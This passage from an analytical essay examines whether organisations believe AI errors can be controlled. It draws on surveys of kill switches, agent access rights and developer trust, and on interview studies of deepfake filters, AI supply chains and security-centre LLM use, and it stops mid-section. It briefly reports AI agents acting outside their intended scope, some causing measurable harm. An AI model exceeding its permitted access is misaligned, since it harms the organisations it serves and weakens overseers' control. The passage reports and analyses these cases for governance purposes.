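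An hour can be too long to take to stop a system. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and the firm lost $440 million within 45 minutes. A company that needs 45 minutes to stop a system is in the faster third by ISACA's measure.

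The American Banker headline misrepresents a survey. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Their institutions ranged from community banks with under $1 billion to ones with more than $50 billion (Wolters Kluwer, *Survey highlights AI governance and other ongoing needs for banking institutions*, 2026). When asked which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for, 34% chose kill switches, the means of shutting a model down, and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

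Corporate Compliance Insights correctly described the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared. American Banker added the two percentages and wrote that 72% of banks lack these things. But a bank that is well prepared in every area still has a weakest one, and a bank without a kill switch may consider some other gap worse, so the true share of banks without kill switches could be higher or lower than 34%.

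### Confidence without the safeguard

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked companies about both their confidence and their practice regarding a single safeguard. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The 202 respondents were IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents, TechInformed reported.

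The safeguard was least-privilege access, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, a shop's chatbot might be able to read the returns policy and look up orders, but not open the payroll. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were very confident (48.5%) or somewhat confident (45.5%) that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 32.7% described least privilege when asked how their agents actually get access.

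Another 38.1% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, while 7.9% reviewed it rarely or never. Nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

These figures limit how far helplessness can explain the missing safeguard. About 190 of the 202 respondents were confident, and 66 used least privilege. Even if all 66 were among the confident, at least 124 of the other 136 were too. So at least nine in ten of those without the safeguard were confident, to varying degrees, that their agents' access was already under control, which looks like overconfidence.

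However, respondents who said they were "somewhat confident" may have had a lot of doubt. Counting only the very confident lowers the minimum from 124 of the 136 to 32, or about a quarter. Some of the confidence may be reasonable, since a company that reviews broad access often and carefully could keep it close to what agents need. EMA also relied solely on respondents' accounts of what their companies do.

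Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, suggested that the gap exists because such confidence reflects compliance. In his experience, the company has a policy, staff agree to follow it, and everyone assumes that following it makes the company secure. If so, a written policy may cause overconfidence, at least when nothing enforces it. In the EMA survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, including 29% who had suffered measurable harm and 36% who had caught the action in time.

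The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found a similar mismatch in a survey commissioned by the security company Token Security. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations were highly confident in their visibility (their knowledge of the agents they run), but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half were therefore in both groups. That may partly be a good sign, because a company that searches hard finds more hidden agents and then has better grounds for confidence.

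In that survey, confidence was no higher than practice on another safeguard, retiring agents that are no longer used. Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for this, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired such agents fully. Evidently, leaders who report high control in one area don't always report it in others.

How much control companies say they have can depend more on the wording of the question than on the state of the company. In EMA's survey, 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep pace with changes in AI agents, while 77% of IBM's respondents said that adoption was outpacing their governance. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by the data-security company Rubrik expected agents to outpace their guardrails within a year. Of the 3,235 leaders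 Deloitte surveyed in 24 countries, 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents.

The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a wide spread. People asked how confident they are in their own framework have a reason to defend their work, while those asked whether adoption is moving too fast can blame the pace of change or their colleagues.

Companies' answers also depend on how demanding the question is. An executive could have some confidence in a bank's AI governance without being sure that the bank would pass an audit. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), 90% of respondents at financial institutions had at least some confidence in the governance of their AI tools. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), only 18% of banking executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls.

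Most of the sponsors sell products or services that these results make seem necessary. IBM sells AI consulting and software, ISACA sells training and credentials in AI risk, and Cequence, Token Security and Rubrik sell security products. Commercial interest probably influences which questions a sponsor asks and which number it puts in the headline. It doesn't obviously explain why the results conflict, since a security company can sell both to customers who feel out of control and to customers whose confidence seems misplaced.

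### Distrust of AI output

Most programmers in the surveys below use AI tools to write code, and they see the errors themselves. They are also more likely than executives to work somewhere small. About 27% of respondents to *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, worked alone or in organisations with fewer than 20 people.

Stack Overflow has published two figures for the share of programmers who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, but the original results in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) give 33%. Another of its pages uses both figures within two paragraphs. The full answers from that survey and the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) explain the difference.

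| Trust in the accuracy of AI output | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |
| Number of answers | 37,302 | 33,244 |

The fall in trust from 40% to 29% appears to include only people who "somewhat" trust AI, with the decimals cut off. Adding those who "highly" trust it gives a fall from 43% to 33%. So 33% is the better figure for 2025, but comparing it with the 40% from 2024 understates the decline. By either measure, trust fell 10 to 11 percentage points. Strong distrust more than doubled, which is a larger relative change.

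How often AI tools err probably explains only part of how much programmers trust them. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany, although programmers in both countries can use the same leading models.

In 2026, Stack Overflow changed its question to ask how much programmers trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and offered answers that described when they trusted it. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Another 6.6% trusted it even for important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

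Stack Overflow added up every answer that involved some trust and reported a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. A programmer who checks every line might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The 31% also doesn't match either way of counting the 2025 answers.

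DORA, Google's research programme on software development, also found limited trust. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. Of these, 24% trusted AI a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it a little or not at all, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*. The 2024 version of the question, in DORA's *Survey Questions*, covered the quality of AI-generated code over the previous three months and had "somewhat" as its middle answer. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to publicise distrust of them. Despite the limited trust, 90% of respondents used AI at work, according to Google Cloud (2025).

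Distrust is a belief about the model, while fatalism is a belief about what one's own actions can achieve. A person can have either belief without the other. A programmer who expects a third of the AI's code to be wrong, but is sure that her tests will catch nearly all of it, distrusts the AI and has high perceived control. Another programmer who thinks the code is usually fine, but that nobody can do anything about the occasional disaster, is a fatalist, though he would look more trusting in a survey.

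The 48% who trust output that they can easily verify evidently believe that at least one safeguard, checking, works. Research on protective behaviour calls this belief response efficacy. About half of the respondents, at most, could therefore be complete fatalists, and the true share is surely much smaller, because people who keep AI away from important decisions also limit the damage it can do.

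Programmers' use of AI supports this reading. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where an error reaches customers at once. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that lack of trust was the most common barrier to learning with AI, and that only 1% of respondents used AI without documentation or other sources. One would not expect these habits from people who had given up on controlling AI errors, though the habits could have other causes, such as company rules.

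Worry about errors also doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI more. In 2025, 87% of Stack Overflow's survey respondents were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents, and 14% used agents at work every day. Stack Overflow's smaller follow-up, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that daily use had reached 37% by April 2026.

Companies also act on their worries. 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* covers a survey by Apono, which sells access controls. In the survey, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said concerns about security and data had slowed deployments of AI agents, added review steps or reduced what the systems were allowed to do. Apono has a commercial interest in these concerns, but the responses still suggest that companies are far from resigned to the risks.

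### Which beliefs the questions measure

The survey questions fit the four beliefs that the furniture manager might hold only loosely at best.

| Question | Closest belief | Who else might give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: accountable for systems not fully controlled | Control is someone else's business | A leader who controls most of the system |
| IBM: adoption outpacing governance | Others could control the errors, but we can't | A leader with the budget to catch up next year |
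| IBM: not completely prepared | Others could control the errors, but we can't | A cautious leader who is nearly ready |
| Rubrik, in Security MEA: agents will outpace guardrails | The technology will spread regardless | A leader who intends to slow it down |
| ISACA: don't know how fast we could halt AI | None, since it measures knowledge | An auditor who has not asked the engineers |
| Wolters Kluwer: least prepared for a shutdown | None, since it ranks weaknesses | A bank that is well prepared overall |
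| EMA, in SecureWorld: confident of no excess access | None, since it expresses high perceived control | A leader who has never checked |
| Stack Overflow and DeBellis and colleagues: little trust in output | None, since it is about the model | A programmer who tests everything |

None of the questions separates people who believe nobody can make AI errors rarer from other respondents. Such people could be among IBM's two-thirds, ISACA's 56% or the programmers who distrust AI, but none of those percentages estimates how many there are.

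For *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, Storer (2025) interviewed eight software professionals for DORA. Several expressed something closer to fatalism, although about misuse of AI rather than its errors. They thought malicious use of AI coding tools was inevitable. Storer recommended safeguards that don't depend on eliminating bad actors, including code review, automated testing and running AI-generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

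## How do practitioners explain leaving a safeguard out?

Practitioners who leave a safeguard out often tell interviewers that other people would get round it, that it is someone else's job, or that they lack the time, data or authority for it. They seldom say that nothing could work. Some do say that harm is inevitable, most clearly the makers of a free deepfake program, but that belief explains less of the makers' behaviour than they suggested. Many practitioners who distrust AI respond by checking its work.

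Interviews can show what someone means by "we can't control it", which surveys rarely do. They are weaker evidence of what caused a decision, because people explain it afterwards and may rather say "it wouldn't have worked" than "we didn't want to pay for it". A belief is more likely to be the cause if it fits everything the person did and didn't do, and more likely to be a justification if they had another good reason to leave the safeguard out or later adopted it under pressure without changing their mind. If the furniture manager says no check could catch invented policies, then installs one the week a customer sues, her doubts probably weren't the reason she hadn't installed one before.

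### A filter that anyone could remove

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a volunteer project that makes free deepfake software. They cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses. A pornographic deepfake is a model error in the broad sense because it is a harmful output, but the software is working as its makers intended. The problem is therefore closer to prompt injection, where somebody wants the bad result, than to a chatbot inventing a returns policy.

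David Gray Widder, the lead author, interviewed eleven leaders, developers, moderators and users of the software. All were men, and most were in the United States or Europe. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers also followed the project's chat server and its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They picked this project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so its members had probably thought harder about misuse than most people who make such software.

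The leaders had discussed two safeguards. One was a filter that would recognise pornographic images and refuse to process them. The other was a watermark, visible or hidden in the file, to mark each video as a deepfake. Many participants saw "no point" in such restrictions, and their argument went roughly like this:

1. The software is open source, so anyone may read its code, change it and pass on the changed version.
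2. Someone who dislikes the filter can therefore delete it.
3. That person can also publish the filterless copy, known as a fork, and other users will switch to it.
4. The fork will have no ethical rules and no moderators, so abuse will be easier there than it is now.

One leader thought that by adding filters the project would be "shooting yourself in the foot".

The claim that anyone can delete the filter is correct when users have the code. As one participant pointed out, some deepfake apps run on a company's own servers and do filter out nude pictures, which works because users never get the code. A deployer such as the furniture shop is in the same position. Its customers can try to trick the chatbot, but they can't delete the program that checks its replies.

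Some participants also objected on moral grounds, saying that forcing restrictions on people would require the project to "actively invade our user systems". Someone who believes this would reject even a filter that worked perfectly.

The belief that deepfakes were inevitable supported the case against restrictions by making the project's own choices seem unimportant. An anonymous Reddit user had released the original face-swapping program, and it had spread widely before the current leaders took over. Many participants concluded that the technology would advance with or without them. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. When discussing the likelihood that someone had used the software to try to influence an election, a leader said those people would otherwise have used another app. He also said that deepfakes were coming whether or not he took part.

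Others applied this reasoning to the law. They expected bans to drive deepfakes underground, or to leave the technology to countries that ignored the bans. One participant recalled that copies of a program popular with music pirates spread widely after GitHub removed it. He thought restricting access to the deepfake software would backfire too.

The belief that others will remove the filter implies that it won't prevent abuse with this software, while the belief that deepfakes are inevitable implies that even a perfect filter would only move the abuse to a rival program. Someone who holds both beliefs can reject almost any restriction without looking at how it would perform.

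### What a removable filter could still do

One participant disagreed. He said that most people who want to make abusive pornography care only about the result, not how the software works, and that they already had to do a fair amount of setup by hand. He thought building restrictions into the software "would stop a lot of people", though not "very good programmers".

He and the leaders agreed that a filter could be removed. They disagreed about how many people would end up without one, which depends mostly on whether someone shares a fork without the filter and how many people find it. Suppose 1,000 people want to use the software for abuse and 5% of them are able to delete a filter. If nobody shares such a fork, the filter stops 950 people. If someone does and 600 people find it, 20 of the other 400 delete the filter themselves and the filter still stops 380. The leaders would be right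 only if nearly everyone found the fork, or if the loss of moderation did more harm than the filter prevented. The interviews contain no estimate of either. Widder and colleagues recommended that researchers study how well such restrictions last.

Losing moderation may not change much about what the worst users do, because moderators have little influence over people who hide what they are doing. One leader said of people who make pornographic deepfakes that "they're not going to tell us".

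Other remarks by participants also support the dissenter. Some were reassured by how much effort a convincing deepfake takes, and a minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the software difficult on purpose to deter people with bad intentions. If effort deters such people, a filter that takes effort to remove should deter them too. But the guess was probably wrong, because one participant who developed the software said he wanted to make it as accessible as possible.

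### What the project did instead

The project's leaders stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses only. They banned sexual content from the forum and chat server, refused technical help to anyone making pornographic deepfakes, and expelled people who asked for such help. One leader called refusing support the "best" they could do. Since the software is hard to use, a person who can't get help may well give up. Widder and colleagues write that these efforts had clear effects, but the researchers had no count of abusive videos from before and after.

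The leaders refused to help abusers, which is hard to reconcile with their belief that misuse is inevitable. If an abuser will switch to another app, refusing to help him is as pointless as filtering his videos. Their belief that others would remove the filter fits their behaviour better, because nobody can edit a refusal out of the code. It explains why they refused to help abusers but didn't add a filter, so it may well have contributed to that choice.

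Some explanations also seem to be justifications after the fact. A leader who regretted having no control over how people used the software had helped to choose the licence that gave this control away. The GNU General Public License lets anyone run, change and share the program, and the project can't withdraw the licence without the consent of many anonymous contributors. But the leaders could still include a filter under this licence. They also had a practical reason to keep the software open. A moderator said that closing it would "kill the project" by cutting off free help and ideas.

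When the program crashes, it can produce a log of what it was doing, and one leader sometimes learned from these logs that a user was making pornography. He conceded that one could argue for banning such users immediately. But the logs helped him improve the software, so he tried not to read that part, and he added that he couldn't stop people anyway. He knew about the abuse and could have banned the users, but he excused himself from doing so because he believed he lacked control.

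Outside pressure led the project to adopt safeguards that its members' own convictions had not. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and the chat service Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to being delisted and blocked. He also adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before it would lift the login page. Participants did not describe becoming more confident that they could prevent abuse.

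The belief that a filter would be easy to remove probably contributed to the decision to leave it out, while the belief in inevitability seems more like a way to feel comfortable with that decision. Eleven interviews from one unusual project can't show how often either happens elsewhere.

### Someone else's part of the chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain. Commercial AI products usually have many contributors. In the paper's example, a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant might begin as academic research, become a free model that anyone can download, and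 reach the plant through a contractor who trains it further on site.

Practitioners who built general-purpose tools placed responsibility for harm on the people who used the tools. One compared the work to making machines that make pipe. If a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels, the practitioner said, the machine's maker has no idea how to prevent the harm.

An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, because he had assembled the demonstrations from existing parts. He also didn't check the translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about the problem and thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible.

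Participants believed that control increases as a system gets closer to a particular use, yet engineers at that end of the chain also placed responsibility on others. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between him and the users. His company vetted its customers, a safeguard that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't easily apply. He expected vetting to become harder as the business grew, because staff would not be able to meet every customer in person.

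The translation engineer probably left bias unchecked because he thought it wasn't his job. Widder and Nafus heard his remarks as statements of fact, not excuses, and he began the interview by apologising that his simple project had so little to offer a study of ethics. But his employer had divided the work in a way that gave him this impression and also left no one responsible for the check. Persuading him that he could reduce bias would not have given him the time or the instruction to do so.

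Another participant's team supplied tools for face detection, which finds out whether a picture contains a face. With a few additions, such tools can also recognise whose face it is, so the team removed the parts that would have made this too easy. The participant knew that anyone could still train a recognition model, just as the deepfake project's leaders knew that anyone could delete a filter. The team went ahead because making misuse harder was enough. Knowing that people can get round a safeguard therefore doesn't lead anyone to leave it out unless they also think a safeguard is worth having only if it stops everybody.

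Practitioners can also be wrong about what others in the supply chain have done. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations that build, sell or use services based on language models. They asked about daily work and didn't raise the subject of trust, to avoid steering the answers. Some practitioners wrongly believed that others had already carried out tasks meant to make a service trustworthy, and designed their own part accordingly. A product manager said that people trust a problem to be someone else's "down the line", so they pass it along and nobody ever deals with it.

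This is the clearest case in these studies of a belief causing an omission. Someone who thinks a colleague has tested a model has no reason to test it again, and the product manager had little to gain by admitting that this happens. But the belief is nearly the opposite of fatalism, because the person thinks the errors are under control. Showing them that testing works would not change what they do, but telling them that nobody had tested the model probably would.

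Each supply chain in the study had more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so most participants could not have found out what everyone else had done. A product manager at a company that used one of these services admitted relying on a long relationship with the supplier, and wondered whether "trust but verify" would be better.

### What employers leave room for

Some practitioners know what ought to be done but can't do it within their jobs. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study said he had no time in a normal week for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another said his company was too focused on growth for ethics to be a big concern. At a third company, a researcher who talked to customers thought he could add something to the ethics assessments, but software engineers usually filled them in and he didn't see it as his role.

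Balayn and colleagues describe a safeguard that a supplier left out for lack of time. The supplier let some customers try an unfinished service, which was more likely to make mistakes. One of its customer service agents said that the customer, or else the supplier, should explain the service's limits to all the testers. The supplier did not have time to do this during the test sessions, so "at some point we trust the customer to do that". Because the shortage of time came first in this account, the trust looks like a justification, though the agent was open about the trade-off.

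Explanations that cited competition came closer to fatalism. Six participants accepted that their colleagues meant well but thought meaningful governance was practically impossible while companies were racing to build language models. An employee responsible for AI governance wanted their organisation to do more than the law required but understood why it released products quickly, calling it "survival for the company". Thirteen employees of suppliers distrusted their employers over the ethics of their AI services but stayed to keep their jobs.

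These people thought their employers could do more to control the errors but would not, or could not afford to. An individual employee may be right about this, in which case the employer's priorities cause the omission and the employee's low perceived control merely reflects them. The explanation is harder to accept from a company, because a company that says competition forces it to release an untested product has still chosen to release it.

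Employees with little formal authority sometimes found ways to act. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer who had watched videos supplied by a client for what it called "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and the system would have recorded their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest, without openly refusing it.

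### Safeguards that people recommend and do not use

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for attacks. They constantly receive alerts, most of them false alarms, and some analysts now use language models to summarise or sort the alerts. If a model wrongly dismisses a real attack, the intruder may stay in the network unnoticed.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in such centres at 17 organisations. They included analysts, engineers, managers and "red teamers", who test defences by attacking them. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, participants drew their ideal workflow with a language model in it, rated five risks, and proposed ways to reduce each one. The researchers recorded what participants had done separately from what they only imagined.

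In almost all the interviews, participants brought up document retrieval as a natural way to reduce hallucination, but only one reported using it. Another may have been using it too, since they described a knowledge base that junior analysts search through a language model. The participant who clearly used retrieval did so to help train new staff, not to judge alerts.

Thurner and colleagues give no reason for this gap, and it would be a mistake to assume it was fatalism. People who recommend retrieval evidently think it works, so they have high response efficacy. They may have lacked the means to build it, or not got round to it. Practices were also changing during the interview period, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026. One engineer's centre was still testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview, and had put it into regular use by a later update.

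The method probably also widened the gap, because participants were designing an ideal system on a virtual whiteboard, where they could add retrieval without paying for it or building it. A furniture manager given the same exercise might propose many safeguards she had never considered buying.

Participants were more forthcoming about fine-tuning (training an existing model further on one's own examples). Many imagined it as a remedy for several risks, but none had done it. They said they lacked the data, resources or expertise, and one analyst called it "disproportionate" for a centre to train its own model. This is low self-efficacy, but their assessment sounds accurate. The belief probably contributed to the omission, but the lack of data would have contributed even if they had been confident.

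Almost all participants thought that hosting models on their own premises would easily prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet 19 of the 25 said they used commercial cloud services at work. Since they believed this safeguard would work, they could hardly explain leaving it out by saying that nothing could be done.

Most participants did not blame the model for its errors. About half traced hallucinations to missing context, and one engineer spoke of "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". A manager described a model that kept reporting the nightly backups as suspected theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. The deployer can fix an error with that kind of cause. But Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants were experts in security, not language models, and may have misjudged the causes.

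A few statements were more fatalistic. An engineer worried that a model might prioritize common threats and miss rare, sophisticated ones, but said this was "really not up to us" because it depended on the supplier's training data. The centre could not control the training, but it could still test the model on records of rare attacks. Others thought that there was no reliable defence against prompt injection, or that a model would always fail against an attack unlike any in its training data.

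One engineer compared the spread of language models to a train at full speed and said there was "no turning back now". Most participants thought AI's arrival was inevitable but the damage from its errors was not, and they insisted that a person should check the model's output before anyone acted on it.

Human review can also disappear without anyone deciding against it. A manager predicted that an analyst would skip the review once because the model had been right so far, then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions and nobody had noticed. The manager didn't report seeing this happen, but a few participants admitted that they didn't always verify what a model told them, because of things like time pressure, tiredness and habit. None of these reasons is a belief about whether errors can be controlled, and an analyst who gradually stops reviewing probably trusts the model too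 much.

### When distrust leads to checking

Three studies of people who work with language models found many who had strong doubts about AI and took more precautions, not fewer. The studies show that distrust alone seldom makes people give up. They don't refute the idea that fatalism reduces protection, because most of these people distrusted the model but didn't doubt their own ability to catch its mistakes.

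Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied teams at Microsoft building language models into products. They interviewed 26 engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Of the 332 who replied, 182 answered the part about language models. Even after extensive testing, teams often doubted their features were reliable, and one participant said their product had surprised them several times.

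These teams put more effort into safeguards outside the model. All the teams interviewed released new features in stages, first to colleagues and then to larger groups of customers, so they could withdraw a bad version early. One team found this way that its new feature was "pretty buggy". Some teams also had guardrails, such as programs that check an answer's format or block harmful text.

In the survey, 44.2% of respondents had tried extensive guardrails, and about 93% of those (41.3% of all respondents) had found them at least somewhat useful. Similarly, 36.4% had tried automatic alerts when something goes wrong, and 34.2% of all respondents had found them at least somewhat useful. Fewer than half had tried each safeguard, so doubt did not always lead people to try them. The survey does not show why the others hadn't, though some may have worked on features that didn't need them.

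The teams said they added the extra safeguards partly because they distrusted language models. That is plausible for guardrails, but staged release was already standard practice at Microsoft, so those teams would have used it whatever they thought of the models. The company also maintained shared lists of content to block, which saved each team some work. A small deployer with the same doubts would have to buy or build these things. The researchers set out to collect solutions, so they were more likely to hear about safeguards that teams had adopted than ones they had abandoned.

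Nahar and colleagues also found a misunderstanding that could encourage fatalism. Programmers are used to tests that ordinary software must pass every time. One data scientist said that engineers expected the same of language models, when 63 failures on a benchmark might be acceptable and just show the system's limits. An engineer who treats any imperfect score as failure confuses reducing errors with eliminating them. Several teams brought in data scientists to help write the tests, partly because the data scientists better understood a model's limits.

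Safeguards can also give people too much confidence. One participant counted three levels of protection: the model's training, an instruction to answer politely and avoid legal and medical questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real guardrail. That seems to undervalue the instruction slightly, since a few sentences of warning cut cheating by about three-quarters in Kouremetis's experiment. Still, a team that treats all three as equally reliable will overestimate its protection.

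For *Vibe Analysis* (2026), Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 people in eight countries who make charts and maps for a living about their use of language models. Most did not fully trust the models, and eleven described hallucinations. Ten shared a model's work only after changing or checking it, four kept it for internal use, and four shared it openly. One said that experience had taught them not to trust a model, "so I always check". This person directly attributed their checking to distrust, although people who know that a researcher is interested in checking may exaggerate how much they do.

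The checks were often weak. Eight people mentioned the most common one, looking for visible errors, which one participant called the "sniff test". Five checked a few data points, and five compared summary figures such as the minimum and maximum with the original data. But another participant said the most common problem was code that ran properly but grouped the data wrongly, giving results that looked fine at first glance. Comparing results with the original data is more likely to catch these errors than a sniff test, which would miss many of them.

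Some participants stopped using the model rather than accept its errors. One asked for a map with certain states shaded. The model left out one state, then added it along with the whole eastern seaboard, and then coloured in the Canadian provinces. After several more attempts, the participant made the map by hand and thought it less attractive but "at least accurate". Eight of the 18 would not use language models with sensitive data at all. Refusing to use a model for a task is also a safeguard, and a very effective one if someone else can do the work.

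Unclear responsibility had different effects in different workplaces. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to leave a problem alone if it seemed to be someone else's responsibility. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports more caution among 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Participants were comfortable with a language model that made suggestions for a person to accept or reject. They grew uneasy when it took part in decisions like a colleague, because it was then unclear who would answer for a mistake. Teams responded by adding reviews or giving the model a narrower task. If they still could not settle who was responsible, they often chose not to use the model, even when they expected it to perform well.

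The difference may be who would take the blame. The translation engineer could leave bias for the next engineer and the client to deal with. A software engineer in the study by Vishwarupe and colleagues was happy to take a model's suggestions as long as the decision was the engineer's own, explaining, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision".

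## Why might a belief in uncontrollability reduce protection, or increase it?

A deployer who believes that nobody can control model errors has less reason to pay for safeguards that prevent them, but more reason to limit the damage or avoid using the system. Economics and three psychological theories imply that people are less likely to adopt a safeguard that seems futile. The theories differ on what happens as the threat grows, and none implies that a fatalist must end up unprotected.

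### What a safeguard is worth

A deployer that wants to save money should adopt a safeguard if

*e* × *n* × *p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Here *n* is the number of outputs a month, *p* is the share of them that contain an error, *q* is the share of those errors that cause a loss, and *L* is the loss from each such error. Their product is the monthly loss without the safeguard. The deployer believes the safeguard would prevent a share *e* of that loss, and the safeguard costs *C* a month, including staff time spent on false alarms.

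Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, 2% are wrong, and one in 20 of those costs the company $400. Of the 2,000 wrong answers, 100 are costly, and the company loses $40,000 a month. A program that checks the answers costs $8,000 a month, so it breaks even if it prevents 20% of the loss. A manager who believes it would prevent 10% expects it to save only $4,000, so she declines it. If it would really prevent 50%, it would save $20,000, and her mistake costs the company a net $12,000 a month.

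This manager thinks the checker would do something, so she isn't a fatalist. But any estimate below 20% would lead her not to buy it, so her pessimism does as much harm here as fatalism would. A manager whose estimate was 25% would also be badly wrong about the checker, but she would buy it.

The break-even point depends on how many answers the chatbot gives. If it gave a million a month and the checker still cost $8,000, the checker would only have to prevent 2% of the loss. The manager who believed it would prevent 10% would buy it, and a large company would have to be almost completely fatalistic to turn it down. At 10,000 answers a month, the whole loss is $4,000, so a small shop may turn down even a perfect checker simply because it costs more than it would save.

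The thought that all models make mistakes can make checking seem either more or less worthwhile. If the manager concludes that errors are more common than she had assumed, *p* goes up. With 6% of answers wrong, the loss is $120,000, and a checker that prevents only 10% of it saves $12,000, which is more than the checker costs. If she concludes instead that checking is useless, *e* goes down. Many of the practitioners who distrusted language models and checked their work probably thought *p* was high but did not think *e* was low.

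Security departments have long used a similar calculation. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), published by ENISA, the EU's network security agency, subtracts a safeguard's cost from its expected saving and divides the result by the cost. In its example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each. Anti-virus software that costs €25,000 a year and blocks 80% of the attacks saves €60,000. The net saving is €35,000, a return of 140%. Any safeguard with a positive return also passes the test above.

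ENISA warns that these estimates are rough and often biased by how people perceive the risk. It recommends that organisations rely on their own incident records rather than a vendor's study. This is easier for chatbot errors than for rare break-ins, because a company whose chatbot gives 2,000 wrong answers a month can soon find out whether a checker catches them.

Even a company with accurate beliefs should leave some errors alone. ENISA cites the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who calculated in 2002 that a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on information security. That would be $14,800 a month in the chatbot example. A later study questioned whether any fixed percentage holds, but remaining errors still aren't in themselves a sign of fatalism.

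### Preventing errors and limiting losses

Suppose the company instead caps the loss from each error at $100, for example by limiting what the chatbot can refund. The 100 costly errors still happen, but they cost $10,000 instead of $40,000.

The cap also makes the checker less valuable. With only $10,000 left to lose, a checker that prevents half of the loss saves $5,000 and no longer covers its cost. The checker likewise makes the cap less valuable, because only 50 costly errors remain and the cap saves $15,000 instead of $30,000. A manager who has given up on the checker would therefore gain twice as much from the cap as one who uses a working checker.

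In *The Problem of the Uninsured*, a study of American health insurance, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) use two terms that Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced in 1972. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. Exercise is self-protection against illness, while monitoring one's health is self-insurance, because an illness found early does less harm. In their model the two are substitutes, so when self-protection becomes more effective, people do more of it and less self-insurance. By the same logic, people who think prevention is hopeless should do more to limit the damage.

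That conclusion assumes people who weigh costs and probabilities consistently. Psychologists have developed other accounts of how people respond to danger.

### Rogers: judging the threat and the remedy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain when warnings persuade people to protect themselves. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, a review of the theory, describes the fuller version that he published in 1983. It works roughly like this:

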